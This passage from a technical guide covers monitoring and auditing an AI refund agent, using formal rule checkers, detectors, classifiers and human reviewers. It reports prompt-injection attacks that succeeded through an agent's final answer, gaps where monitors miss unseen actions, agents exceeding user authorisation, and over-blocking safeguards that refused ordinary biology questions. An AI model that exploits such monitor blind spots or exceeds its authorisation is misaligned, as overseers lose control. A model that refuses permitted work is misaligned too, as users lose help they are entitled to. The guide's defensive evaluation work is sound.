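| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

For comparison, the team tested the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, which uses a language model. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the team gave it Tether's policy to read, it blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether's overall 4.7%, but it also caught fewer of the attacks, 89.2%.

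The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. By the team's count, no formal monitor could check 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second, because someone has to judge the content. The paper doesn't make clear which set of runs these percentages are based on. Many other runs used background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block these but doesn't yet track what happens inside them.

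The team also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so it might do worse on new attacks. Even if the 344 attacks had been a random sample not used for tuning, a policy with a perfect score could still miss nearly 1% of such attacks.

### Limits of enforcement

A monitor enforces only the rules it is given. R2 limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so the agent could grant a hundred unjustified refunds of $40 on different orders without breaking it. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, and they warn that it can leave out a condition or add one that isn't in the text. They therefore check that every written requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Writing rules can also take a long time. According to Sistla and colleagues, security specialists needed about five years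 to develop practical policies for SELinux, a system that restricts what programs on a Linux computer may do.

The monitor must also receive every relevant action. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "sending" includes every way to send a message, and some of these may be hard to find in a large system. FORGE covers only the tools and software libraries that its developers have connected to it. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every way the agent can act, and check that the monitor receives the actions taken in each way.

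An agent can cause harm through text alone. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. With their provenance rules in place, 0.2% of the attacks still succeeded. All of these worked through the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check in that test.

For R4, the shop could have the gate deny any message that the grader flags as legal advice. The gate would apply this rule exactly, but the grader's flags would sometimes be wrong. At the specificity of 0.95 assumed earlier, the gate would interrupt about 1,000 harmless conversations a week.

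Enforcement can also prevent a lot of useful work, as the AgentDojo results show. All three set-ups in the table use a simple defence that comes with the benchmark, which repeats the user's original request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |
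| FORGE with stricter information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The success rates in this table include some attacks in which the agent attempted the forbidden action but FORGE blocked it. The stricter rules forbid any action with consequences once the agent has read untrusted content. They stopped only slightly more attacks than the provenance rules did, and the agent completed about half as many tasks under them. They would make the refund agent useless, because every customer's message is untrusted content.

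Because real attacks are rare, most runs that a monitor blocks will be harmless, as with the flags from the shop's grader. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in some of these cases instead of refusing.

R2 already works like this, since staff can approve a refund that the gate has refused. The shop needs enough staff to read these cases properly. If staff approve every request without looking, each large refund will have a valid approval and the gate will work as designed, but no human will have judged whether the customer should get the money.

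## Checking rules about the order of events

The refund gate can check R2 using a single request and a few records. R3, "the agent verifies a customer's identity before any account change", concerns the order of two actions that may be far apart in a conversation. Runtime verification can check such rules by using a program to compare one run of a system with a rule written in a formal language, during the run or afterwards from a log. As *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification* (2024) explains, the program keeps a summary of whatever matters for the rule and updates it at each event.

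The method is older than language models. *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, describes a version for ordinary software that came partly from NASA's Ames Research Center.

### R3 as a formula

The usual language for these rules is linear temporal logic (LTL). It combines propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each event, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators for time.

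| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □p | p is true now and at every later event |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later event |
| ○p | p is true at the next event |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every event before that |

For one customer, let "verify" be true when the agent confirms that customer's identity, and "change" when it changes that customer's account. R3 is then

□¬change ∨ (¬change U verify).

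The account either never changes or doesn't change until the agent has verified the customer. The first half is necessary because "U" requires the verification to happen eventually, and a customer who only wants to track a parcel doesn't need to be verified.

A monitor reports that a rule is violated if no continuation of the trace could satisfy it, satisfied if no continuation could break it, and undecided otherwise.

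Suppose Ana asks the agent to change the delivery address on her own account and on her husband Ben's. R3 must hold for both customers, so the full rule is R3(Ana) ∧ R3(Ben). The monitor can check it by progression, which means rewriting the formula after each event into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. It uses two equivalences:

- □p is the same as p now, and □p from the next event on.
- p U q is the same as q now, or else p now and p U q from the next event on.

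If an event is neither a verification nor a change, both halves of R3 stay as they are. A verification makes the second half true, which makes the whole formula true. A change without an earlier verification makes both halves false.

| Event | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana asks for both changes | R3(Ana) ∧ R3(Ben) | undecided |
| 2. The agent verifies Ana | R3(Ben) | undecided |
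| 3. The agent changes Ana's address | R3(Ben) | undecided |
| 4. The agent changes Ben's address | false | violated |

A simpler check that looked for any verification before the first change would have passed this trace. The verdict is also final, because verifying Ben afterwards can't undo the violation.

If the agent had verified Ben at event 4 instead, the whole rule would have become true and the monitor could have stopped checking. The shop therefore has to decide where a trace ends. If a trace covers one conversation, each conversation needs its own verification. If it covers a customer's whole history, a verification in March permits a change in October.

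An auditor can use the same monitor on a log by replaying each recorded conversation. If the log is complete and the propositions are right, this gives the exact number of R3 violations last month.

### From text to propositions

An agent produces text and tool calls, which have to be translated into propositions before a rule can be checked. TRAC, a method from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), therefore works in two steps. First, a labeller, which can be a program, a classifier or a language model, reads the conversation so far and lists the propositions that are true at the current event. Progression then uses those propositions to update the formula. TRAC reports each verdict with the events that changed the formula, so a reviewer can see how the verdict was reached.

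TRAC is provably sound if the labeller is perfect, meaning it never assigns a wrong proposition or leaves out a relevant one. In that case, no continuation can satisfy a rule that TRAC reports as violated, and none can break a rule that it reports as satisfied.

TRAC is sound, but it doesn't always reach a verdict as early as possible. For example, the formula ◇complain ∨ □¬complain ("the customer complains at some point or never does") is true of every trace, but progression leaves it undecided until the customer complains. Such cases rarely matter in real rules, according to earlier work that Alamdari and colleagues cite.

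The experiments compared TRAC with model judges, which read a whole log and the rules and look for violations themselves. The logs came from agents in three simulated environments, where the tasks were to deliver packages by truck, cook a meal and do school science experiments. One rule was to deliver package 2 before package 1, and another was to measure a substance's temperature before putting it into a box.

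Alamdari and colleagues scored the methods by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the real cases and raises few false ones. They report that TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with small models as labellers, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges.

The correct answers in this comparison came from running TRAC with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. Some of the judges also received the perfect labels, but their scores didn't reliably improve, so their main difficulty was probably reasoning about the order of events rather than recognising them.

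A further experiment used artificial traces of random animals, shapes, colours and numbers. Judges had to decide whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Smaller models' accuracy began to fall when the events were about 10 steps apart and dropped to nearly 50% at longer distances, which went up to 1,000 steps. The largest models stayed accurate on this rule but were less accurate on a more complex one with 16 permitted sequences of events. Accuracy also fell when the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and when each event included more objects. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, didn't reliably improve accuracy.

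The traces became longer as the distance grew, so the experiment can't separate the effects of distance and length. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. A newer model might stay accurate on longer traces, or it might write a short program to check the order, which would in effect be a monitor.

### Matching the verification to the customer

LTL has no variables, so the shop would need a separate copy of R3 for each customer. Newer languages for agents remove this limitation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) derives a language of the same name from a version of LTL with variables. The language turns rules about procedure into a compliance score without using a model as a judge.

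Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, present a monitor that checks such rules before each tool call. In its language, R3 needs only one statement for all customers:

prec(action ∈ {change_account} ∧ account = x, action ∈ {verify_identity} ∧ customer = x)

"Prec" stands for precedence. A change to account x is allowed only after a verification of customer x.

VIGIL translates the trace into a list of facts and the rule into a logical condition on each event. It then passes both to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. In Ana's conversation, the condition on event 4 requires an earlier verification with customer = Ben. The only verification in the facts has customer = Ana, so the solver finds a contradiction and identifies event 4 as the call to block.

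The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs of agents using "skills", packages of instructions and tools for particular jobs. They had labelled 72 runs as breaking the skill's written rules and 80 as harmless.

| Method | Violating runs detected, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 | 76.8% |
| AgentSpec, which checks rules when the agent proposes certain actions | 34 | 12 | 57.6% |
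| Progent, which allows only listed tool calls | 40 | 47 | 50.3% |

The judge, a much newer model than those in the TRAC experiments, still missed a third of the violations. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL beat the next best method by at most 0.3 points. VIGIL's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from keeping track of earlier events.

VIGIL missed one violation of a rule that required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that did both, so the trace recorded only that the script had run. VIGIL also raised a false alarm when an agent rescheduled one calendar event. It uses a language model to turn a skill's documentation into formal statements, and the model had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes.

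The translation also took an average of 4.05 of VIGIL's 4.38 seconds per trace, and the solver's check took 0.27 seconds. The shop can avoid both the delay and the mistranslation by having a person write R3 once and storing a hash of the approved version, as it does for the system prompt.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills. It raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed 34 of them. One finding was that skills from NVIDIA set no limit on retries, so an agent kept submitting the same kind of job to expensive processors after each failure. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

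### Predicting a violation

For R3, the monitor can wait until the agent requests an account change and then block it. Other violations, such as a collision between two cars, become certain only when it is too late to prevent them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the chance of a violation in advance.

ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. From recorded traces, it counts how often each situation follows each other one, and it treats these shares as probabilities. R3 can illustrate the calculation. Suppose that when an unverified customer has asked for a change, the agent's next step is to verify the customer 90% of the time, make the change immediately 4% of the time and ask another question 6% of the time. After another question, the situation is the same as before. The chance p of an eventual violation therefore satisfies

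p = 0.04 + 0.06 · p,

which gives p ≈ 4.3%. The chance of staying safe is 95.7%, and ProbGuard intervenes if this is below a threshold that the operator sets.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard intervened by either halting the robot or adding a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
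|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Per 100 runs, the strictest setting prevented 38 unsafe runs but reduced completed tasks by 49. The warning was a much better trade-off, preventing 27 unsafe runs and reducing completed tasks by 12, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

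The team also tested ProbGuard on driving software that doesn't use a language model. It predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, but the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.3, there were no false alarms on safe drives, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, though a hundredth of a second is too short to be useful. The false-alarm rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, where an alarm no longer distinguished unsafe drives from safe ones.

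The team based its estimates on only 30 traces for each scenario or task although, by its own analysis, it needed at least 185 to keep the error below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Even with enough traces, the method assumes that the next step depends only on the current yes-or-no facts and not on how the agent got there. The counts also come from one version of the agent, so an update can make them outdated. Progression doesn't have this problem, because it makes no assumptions about how likely the agent is to do anything.

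Alamdari and colleagues forecast violations without a learned table of probabilities. They let the agent continue several times for up to three steps and count the continuations that break a rule. If the share is too high, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt, based on what remains of the formula.
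- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced the violation rate, and the agents' task scores did not fall significantly. The best intervention varied, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might see a smaller benefit. The forecasts also require many extra calls to the model, and the simulated steps contain no new input, so a forecast for the refund agent would leave out the customer's replies.

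### What a single trace can't settle

In LTL, the rule that every eligible customer eventually gets a refund is □(owed → ◇refund). A monitor can never report that this rule is violated, because the refund could still come, or that it is satisfied, because another customer could always become entitled to one. An auditor shouldn't record this undecided verdict as a pass.

A deadline solves the problem. ProbGuard's traffic rules include deadlines. For example, a car must start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. The monitor starts a countdown when the light changes, cancels it if the car moves, and reports a violation if the countdown reaches zero. The shop could similarly require refunds within five days. The monitor can alert staff on day four, though it can't issue the refund itself. VIGIL instead checks for unmet obligations when the run ends, which works only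 for obligations that should be met within that run.

Other rules compare runs with each other. The shop may want its agent to treat similar customers alike, so that a German message about a broken kettle gets the same decision as an English one. No single trace can show a violation, because each decision may be acceptable by itself. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) call such rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas an ordinary property classifies individual runs.

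An auditor can create the missing run by sending the same request in both languages. For a program without randomness, one pair with different outcomes would prove a violation. A language model's answers vary, so one pair proves very little. Suppose the agent grants the refund to 90% of English writers and 80% of German ones. A pair of requests then has different outcomes with probability

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%.

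If the agent granted 85% in both languages, the figure would be almost the same, at 25.5%. The auditor therefore has to compare the grant rates in the two languages instead. With 200 conversations in each language, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the ten-point difference about four times in five.

The shop's logs contain many more conversations, but German and English customers may differ in what they buy and why they complain. A difference in the logs is therefore a reason to run the paired test, not proof of unequal treatment. TRAC doesn't cover such comparisons, and Alamdari and colleagues list fairness as future work.

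### Errors in the labels

Progression introduces no errors, but any labelling error carries forward. If the labeller wrongly marks event 2 as a verification of Ben, R3(Ben) becomes true and disappears from the formula. The monitor will then accept any change to Ben's account for the rest of the trace. If the labeller misses a real verification, the monitor will count the next legitimate change as a violation.

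In the TRAC experiments, models labelled 98% to 99% of propositions correctly in the science environment and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in the truck environment. The largest models did no better than the smallest there, so the shop can't assume that paying for a larger model will make the labels more accurate.

Even a good labeller can produce mostly false alarms, as the shop's grader did for R4. Suppose 1,000 conversations a week include an account change, and the agent breaks R3 in one of them. If the labeller misses 2% of the verifications, the monitor reports about 20 violations that didn't happen and at most one that did. The shop therefore has to measure the labeller's error rates too.

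For R3, the shop can remove most of this uncertainty by changing how the agent verifies customers. If the agent asks for a date of birth in the chat and decides whether the answer is good enough, the labeller has to interpret the conversation. The shop can instead have the agent send the answer to a program that compares it with the customer's record and logs the result with the customer's number. Account changes already go through a tool, so the labeller can then look up both propositions in the log, and the gate can block any change that lacks a matching verification.

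R4 has no such solution. In LTL, the rule is □¬legal_advice, which progression reduces to false as soon as the labeller reports legal advice. The formula is exact, but it leaves the original difficulty, deciding what counts as legal advice, to the labeller.

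## Detecting violations that no exact rule describes

The shop's gate can enforce R2 and R3 exactly, but nobody can write an exact test for legal advice. To find violations of R4 while the agent runs, the shop has to use a detector that will sometimes be wrong. Security teams have used such detectors since the 1980s to find intruders in computer systems, and they learned that people start ignoring a detector after only a few errors.

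### Known patterns and anomalies

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two strategies. In signature detection, somebody decides in advance what unwanted behaviour looks like, and a program searches for it. This finds known attacks quickly but tends to miss new ones. In anomaly detection, a program learns what is normal and reports anything unusual. This can find new attacks, but it also reports harmless behaviour that is new.

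A signature for R4 could be the phrase "you should sue", but it would miss "a court would side with you". An anomaly detector trained on the agent's past messages might flag both, but it might also flag the first message about a new product. If the agent was already giving legal advice when the shop collected those messages, the detector would treat legal advice as normal.

Denning described the general form of anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that people who break into a system or abuse it will use it in unusual ways. A program keeps a statistical profile of each user, with figures such as the number of logins per day. In one version, it reports any value more than d standard deviations from the user's average. At most 1/d² of the values can lie that far out, whatever their distribution. For d = 4 this limit is 6.25%, which would still mean many false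 alarms, but the actual rate is usually much lower.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of users. They recorded the system calls that a program makes and noted, for each call, which calls came one, two or three places later. Suppose a normal run is

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close.

If a new run has "open" in place of the second "mmap", 4 of its 18 pairs of calls are missing from the record, a mismatch rate of 22%.

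The main experiments used sendmail, a program that delivers email, and slightly longer windows. The team sent 112 varied test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different entries in the record. With a window of six calls, successful attacks had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. The test messages were artificial, and the team had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use, so the experiments don't establish how many false alarms it would raise there. Somayaji and Forrest's later paper *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* presents a system that automatically delays or aborts unusual calls.

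Forrest and colleagues expected short sequences of calls to be stable because a program's code rarely changes and makes its calls at fixed places. A language model has no such fixed places. The refund agent samples its next tool call, and the result depends on what the customer has written. The shop could still record which tool calls usually follow each other, and a refund without an order lookup might stand out. But an agent can give legal advice without making any unusual tool call, so this method would miss most violations of R4. Forrest and colleagues likewise expected their method to miss intruders who use somebody else's account, because the programs those intruders run behave normally.

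### Why most alarms are false

The shop's grader has already shown how rare violations lead to false alarms. The problem grows with the business. Suppose the shop now handles 100,000 conversations a day and the agent breaks R4 in 1 out of 10,000. A detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant conversations. If v is the violation rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

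v · d / (v · d + (1 − v) · f).

Here the detector raises 9.5 true alarms a day on average and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of the alarms are real. Reducing the false-positive rate would raise that share much more than improving the detection rate to 100%, which would add only half a true alarm a day.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
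| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |

As with the grader, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real.

Axelsson did this calculation for a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten entries each, so 2 in 100,000 groups of ten entries contain an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Several detectors in published tests had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher.

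Alarms can be worth reviewing even when fewer than half are real. If a lawyer's review of one alarm costs $5 and promptly correcting a violation with the customer saves the shop $500 on average, a review is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the shop would pay about $5,050 a day to save $4,750. At 0.1%, it would pay about $550 to save the same amount, even though more than nine out of ten alarms would still be false.

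This assumes that the lawyer reads the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies in power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system long before half its alarms were false.

A false-positive rate also means little without its unit. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of messages will flag about 1% of compliant conversations if each contains ten messages from the agent. An auditor comparing two detectors has to convert their rates to the same unit first.

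### Why good results in papers did not last

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks that scored well in tests, but few companies used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue that this gap exists because intrusion detection differs from tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as recommending products. Not all of their reasons apply equally to the refund agent.

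They argue that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them. This matters less for R4, because lawyers can label examples of legal advice and the shop can train a classifier on them. Like signature detection, the classifier looks for a known kind of violation, but it can also recognise new wordings.

Another difficulty is that an anomaly detector shows the operator that something is unusual, but not whether it is harmful. An analyst may need hours to interpret unusual network traffic, but a lawyer can read a flagged answer about a kettle in a minute, and a language model used as a detector can point to the sentence that triggered the alarm.

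Errors, by contrast, are as much of a problem for the shop as for a network operator. A bad product recommendation does little damage, but each false alarm takes up someone's time or interrupts a customer. The shop can make false alarms less disruptive by having the agent rewrite a flagged answer instead of ending the conversation.

Normal network traffic also varies enormously, and customers' messages probably vary at least as much. After a product recall, a detector trained the month before would flag thousands of ordinary conversations as unusual. An anomaly detector may therefore be more useful for choosing conversations for a person to read than for blocking answers.

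Sommer and Paxson's last concern is that researchers had little realistic data for evaluation. Axelsson couldn't obtain the data from the largest evaluation of the time because of US export restrictions. The shop can test on its own conversations, but an outside auditor needs access to them and can't rely instead on a false-positive rate published for another company's traffic.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

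AI companies now run classifiers alongside their models to detect forbidden content. Anthropic built some of the best-documented ones to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes questions and answers in each category, and another program translates and rephrases them to add variety. The researchers then train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer halfway through.

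The shop could use the same method for R4, with the lawyer's rubric as the constitution. It wouldn't have to wait for thousands of real violations to get training examples. But the classifier would inherit any mistake in the rubric.

In tests described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these first classifiers blocked 95% of the attempts that might otherwise have succeeded, though no detection rate is permanent when people deliberately look for a way past a classifier. They also raised the share of real requests that the service refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation it needed by 23.7%.

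*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. An "exchange classifier" evaluates an answer together with the question, since an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
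| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system in this table adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a large model, according to Anthropic. The company also says the system's refusal rate is 87% lower, which is correct relative to the 0.38% in the original paper. The rate is about a third lower than that of the first system in the table, and two of the more expensive systems refused even fewer queries.

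The 0.05% includes refusals that were right, so the false-positive rate can't be much above it and may be lower. At that rate, the shop would have 50 false alarms among its 100,000 daily conversations, and about one alarm in six would be real. These figures are optimistic for R4, because the 0.05% applies to single queries rather than whole conversations. Also, most people never ask a chatbot anything close to weapons, while many customers with a broken kettle ask about their rights.

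### Where to set the threshold

A classifier outputs a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more violations and interrupts more harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger than before for Claude Fable 5.

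Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so false alarms inconvenienced users less. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced diverted biology questions by about 85%. For the shop, this suggests that a list of permitted answers, such as explaining the returns policy, may be as important as the definition of legal advice.

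A classifier's average trigger rate can hide how often it interferes with particular users. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards active. An auditor of the refund agent should therefore report the false-positive rate for law-related conversations separately, and test the agent with its classifiers on, since customers always use it that way.

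### A cheap filter before a costly one

The two cheapest systems in the table work in stages. A cheap filter screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Because the filter doesn't refuse anything itself, it can have a high false-positive rate without annoying users. If the filter costs c₁ per exchange, the classifier costs c₂, and the filter passes on a share s, the average cost is

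c₁ + s · c₂.

In the system with two exchange classifiers, the small one uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of the traffic to it. Average compute per exchange is therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the larger classifier would use alone, and most of it comes from the small classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues nearly eliminated the filter's computation by using a probe, which scores the text as the model writes it by taking a learned weighted sum of the model's internal values. In an example with a 46-layer model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier, so the average computation is about 0.055 of the classifier's, roughly an eighth of 0.43. For those exchanges, the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's,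 because the two tend to make different mistakes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system for Google's models that uses two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and only the cases in between go to a language model. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money but leaves more decisions to the probe alone.

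A shop that rents its model usually can't read the values inside it, so it would need a small text classifier as its filter. The stages for R4 could work like this:

| Stage | Violations per day | Compliant conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 99,990 |
| Filter: catches 98%, wrongly passes on 5% | 9.8 | 5,000 |
| Grader: catches 97% of those, wrongly flags 1% | 9.5 | 50 |

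The lawyer would have about 60 conversations to read each day instead of 1,000, and the grader would run on only one conversation in 20. The grader may be less accurate on these 5,000 conversations than on ordinary ones, because they are the ones that look most like legal advice, but the calculation assumes that it is equally accurate on both. If it wrongly flags 10% of the 5,000, the lawyer has about 500 false alarms to read. The shop should therefore measure the grader's error rates on the conversations that the filter sends to it.

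### Monitors for agents

Staging also reduces detection somewhat, because the next stage checks only what the filter passes on. Figures from Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, show how large this loss can be. Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users stopped reading these requests carefully, so the company built a two-stage monitor that uses a language model to judge the agent's actions. The blog gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's test results.

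| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that the monitor missed. An action is overeager if the agent does more than the user authorised. Because there were only 52 examples, the true share of misses could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

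The 0.4% false-alarm rate applies to single tool calls. In a run of 25 calls, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 10% if the errors were independent. Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewer against Tether and found that the reviewer blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. They used different tasks, so the match may be a coincidence, but a rate below 1% per action can still cause frequent interruptions.

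OpenAI monitors the programming agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitoring system checked tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. It raised no alerts at the highest severity level. About seven moderate alerts a day is few enough for people to investigate each one.

OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is useful evidence, but it covers only violations that somebody noticed. The monitor may do worse on the violations people miss, which are the main reason to have one.

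### What human reviewers catch

Operators often send flagged cases to people, hoping they will correct the detector's mistakes. Hyrax summarises an Anthropic test in which people had to approve or reject an agent's commands. They blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of them. People blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

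This is some of the evidence on security work that Axelsson lacked, though Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how the company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The comparison omits harmful sessions that those systems missed.

People may do better when they make fewer, more substantial decisions. In ordinary use, according to Hyrax, users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different plan, so these rates don't measure how well people detect danger. Still, the shop has good reason to give its lawyer 60 whole conversations a day instead of 1,000 isolated sentences. It can also mix in known violations to check whether the lawyer still notices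 them.

The shop also needs to know what the detector misses, which requires reading conversations that it didn't flag. A purely random sample is inefficient. If the detector misses one violation every two days, only about 1 in 200,000 unflagged conversations contains one, and a lawyer who read 300 of them a day would find about one violation every two years. Such a sample can show that a detector has failed badly, but it can't confirm a detection rate of 95%.

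Missed violations are easier to find among the conversations that the filter passed on and the grader cleared. In the example above, there are 4,950 of these a day, containing about 0.3 missed violations, or 1 in about 17,000 conversations. Reading 300 of them a day would turn up a missed violation about every two months. The lawyer should still read some conversations that the filter rejected, because otherwise nobody would notice if the filter began to overlook a new kind of legal advice. To estimate the total number of misses, the shop then has to weight each group's result by the group's size.

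Planted violations give a faster estimate of the detection rate. If the shop runs the detector on 100 known examples of legal advice and it flags 95, the detection rate is plausibly between about 89% and 98%. That rate applies only to violations like the planted ones, so when the lawyer finds a real violation that the detector missed, the shop should add it to the test examples.

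## Stating what the audit found

By the end of the audit, the auditor has hash comparisons for R1, the gate's logs for R2 and R3, and a sample of graded conversations for R4. No sample can establish that the agent never gives legal advice, but the shop would conclude this if the report marked all four rules "pass". A sentence such as "some risk of legal advice remains" wouldn't help either, because it is true of every agent and the shop can't act on it.

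### Three forms of finding

| Form | Used for | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, fail or a reason for no verdict | Settings | The approved value, where the program read the live value, and when |
| An upper bound on the violation rate | Tested behaviour | The source and number of inputs, the grader and rubric, the model and its settings, the confidence level and the dates |
| A record of blocked actions or alarms | Rules applied while the agent runs | The period, the actions that reach the monitor, any failures and, for a detector, its error rates |

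*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting details like these. Unlike a system card, which describes the model, an audit card describes the audit. Auditors who fill one in have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

### The statement for the refund agent

Suppose the audit covers the four weeks from 5 October to 1 November 2026, when the agent handled 80,000 conversations. With invented results, the auditor could write:

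- R1 (system prompt): A program compared the live prompt's hash with the approved hash every minute, 40,320 times in all. The result was "pass" 40,311 times, "error" 9 times and never "fail". The auditor did not check the model's weights, because the shop rents the model. This finding ends with the last comparison.
- R2 (refunds): The gate received 160 requests that would have taken an order's refunds above $500. It allowed the 119 with a valid approval and refused the other 41. The payment system's own records contain no refund that bypassed the gate. The protection lasts until somebody changes the gate, the payment credentials or access to the approval record.
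- R3 (identity checks): The agent made 4,000 account changes. Before each one, the verification program had matched the customer's answers with the record for that account. The gate refused 12 other changes. The protection lasts until somebody changes the gate, the verification program or the account tools.
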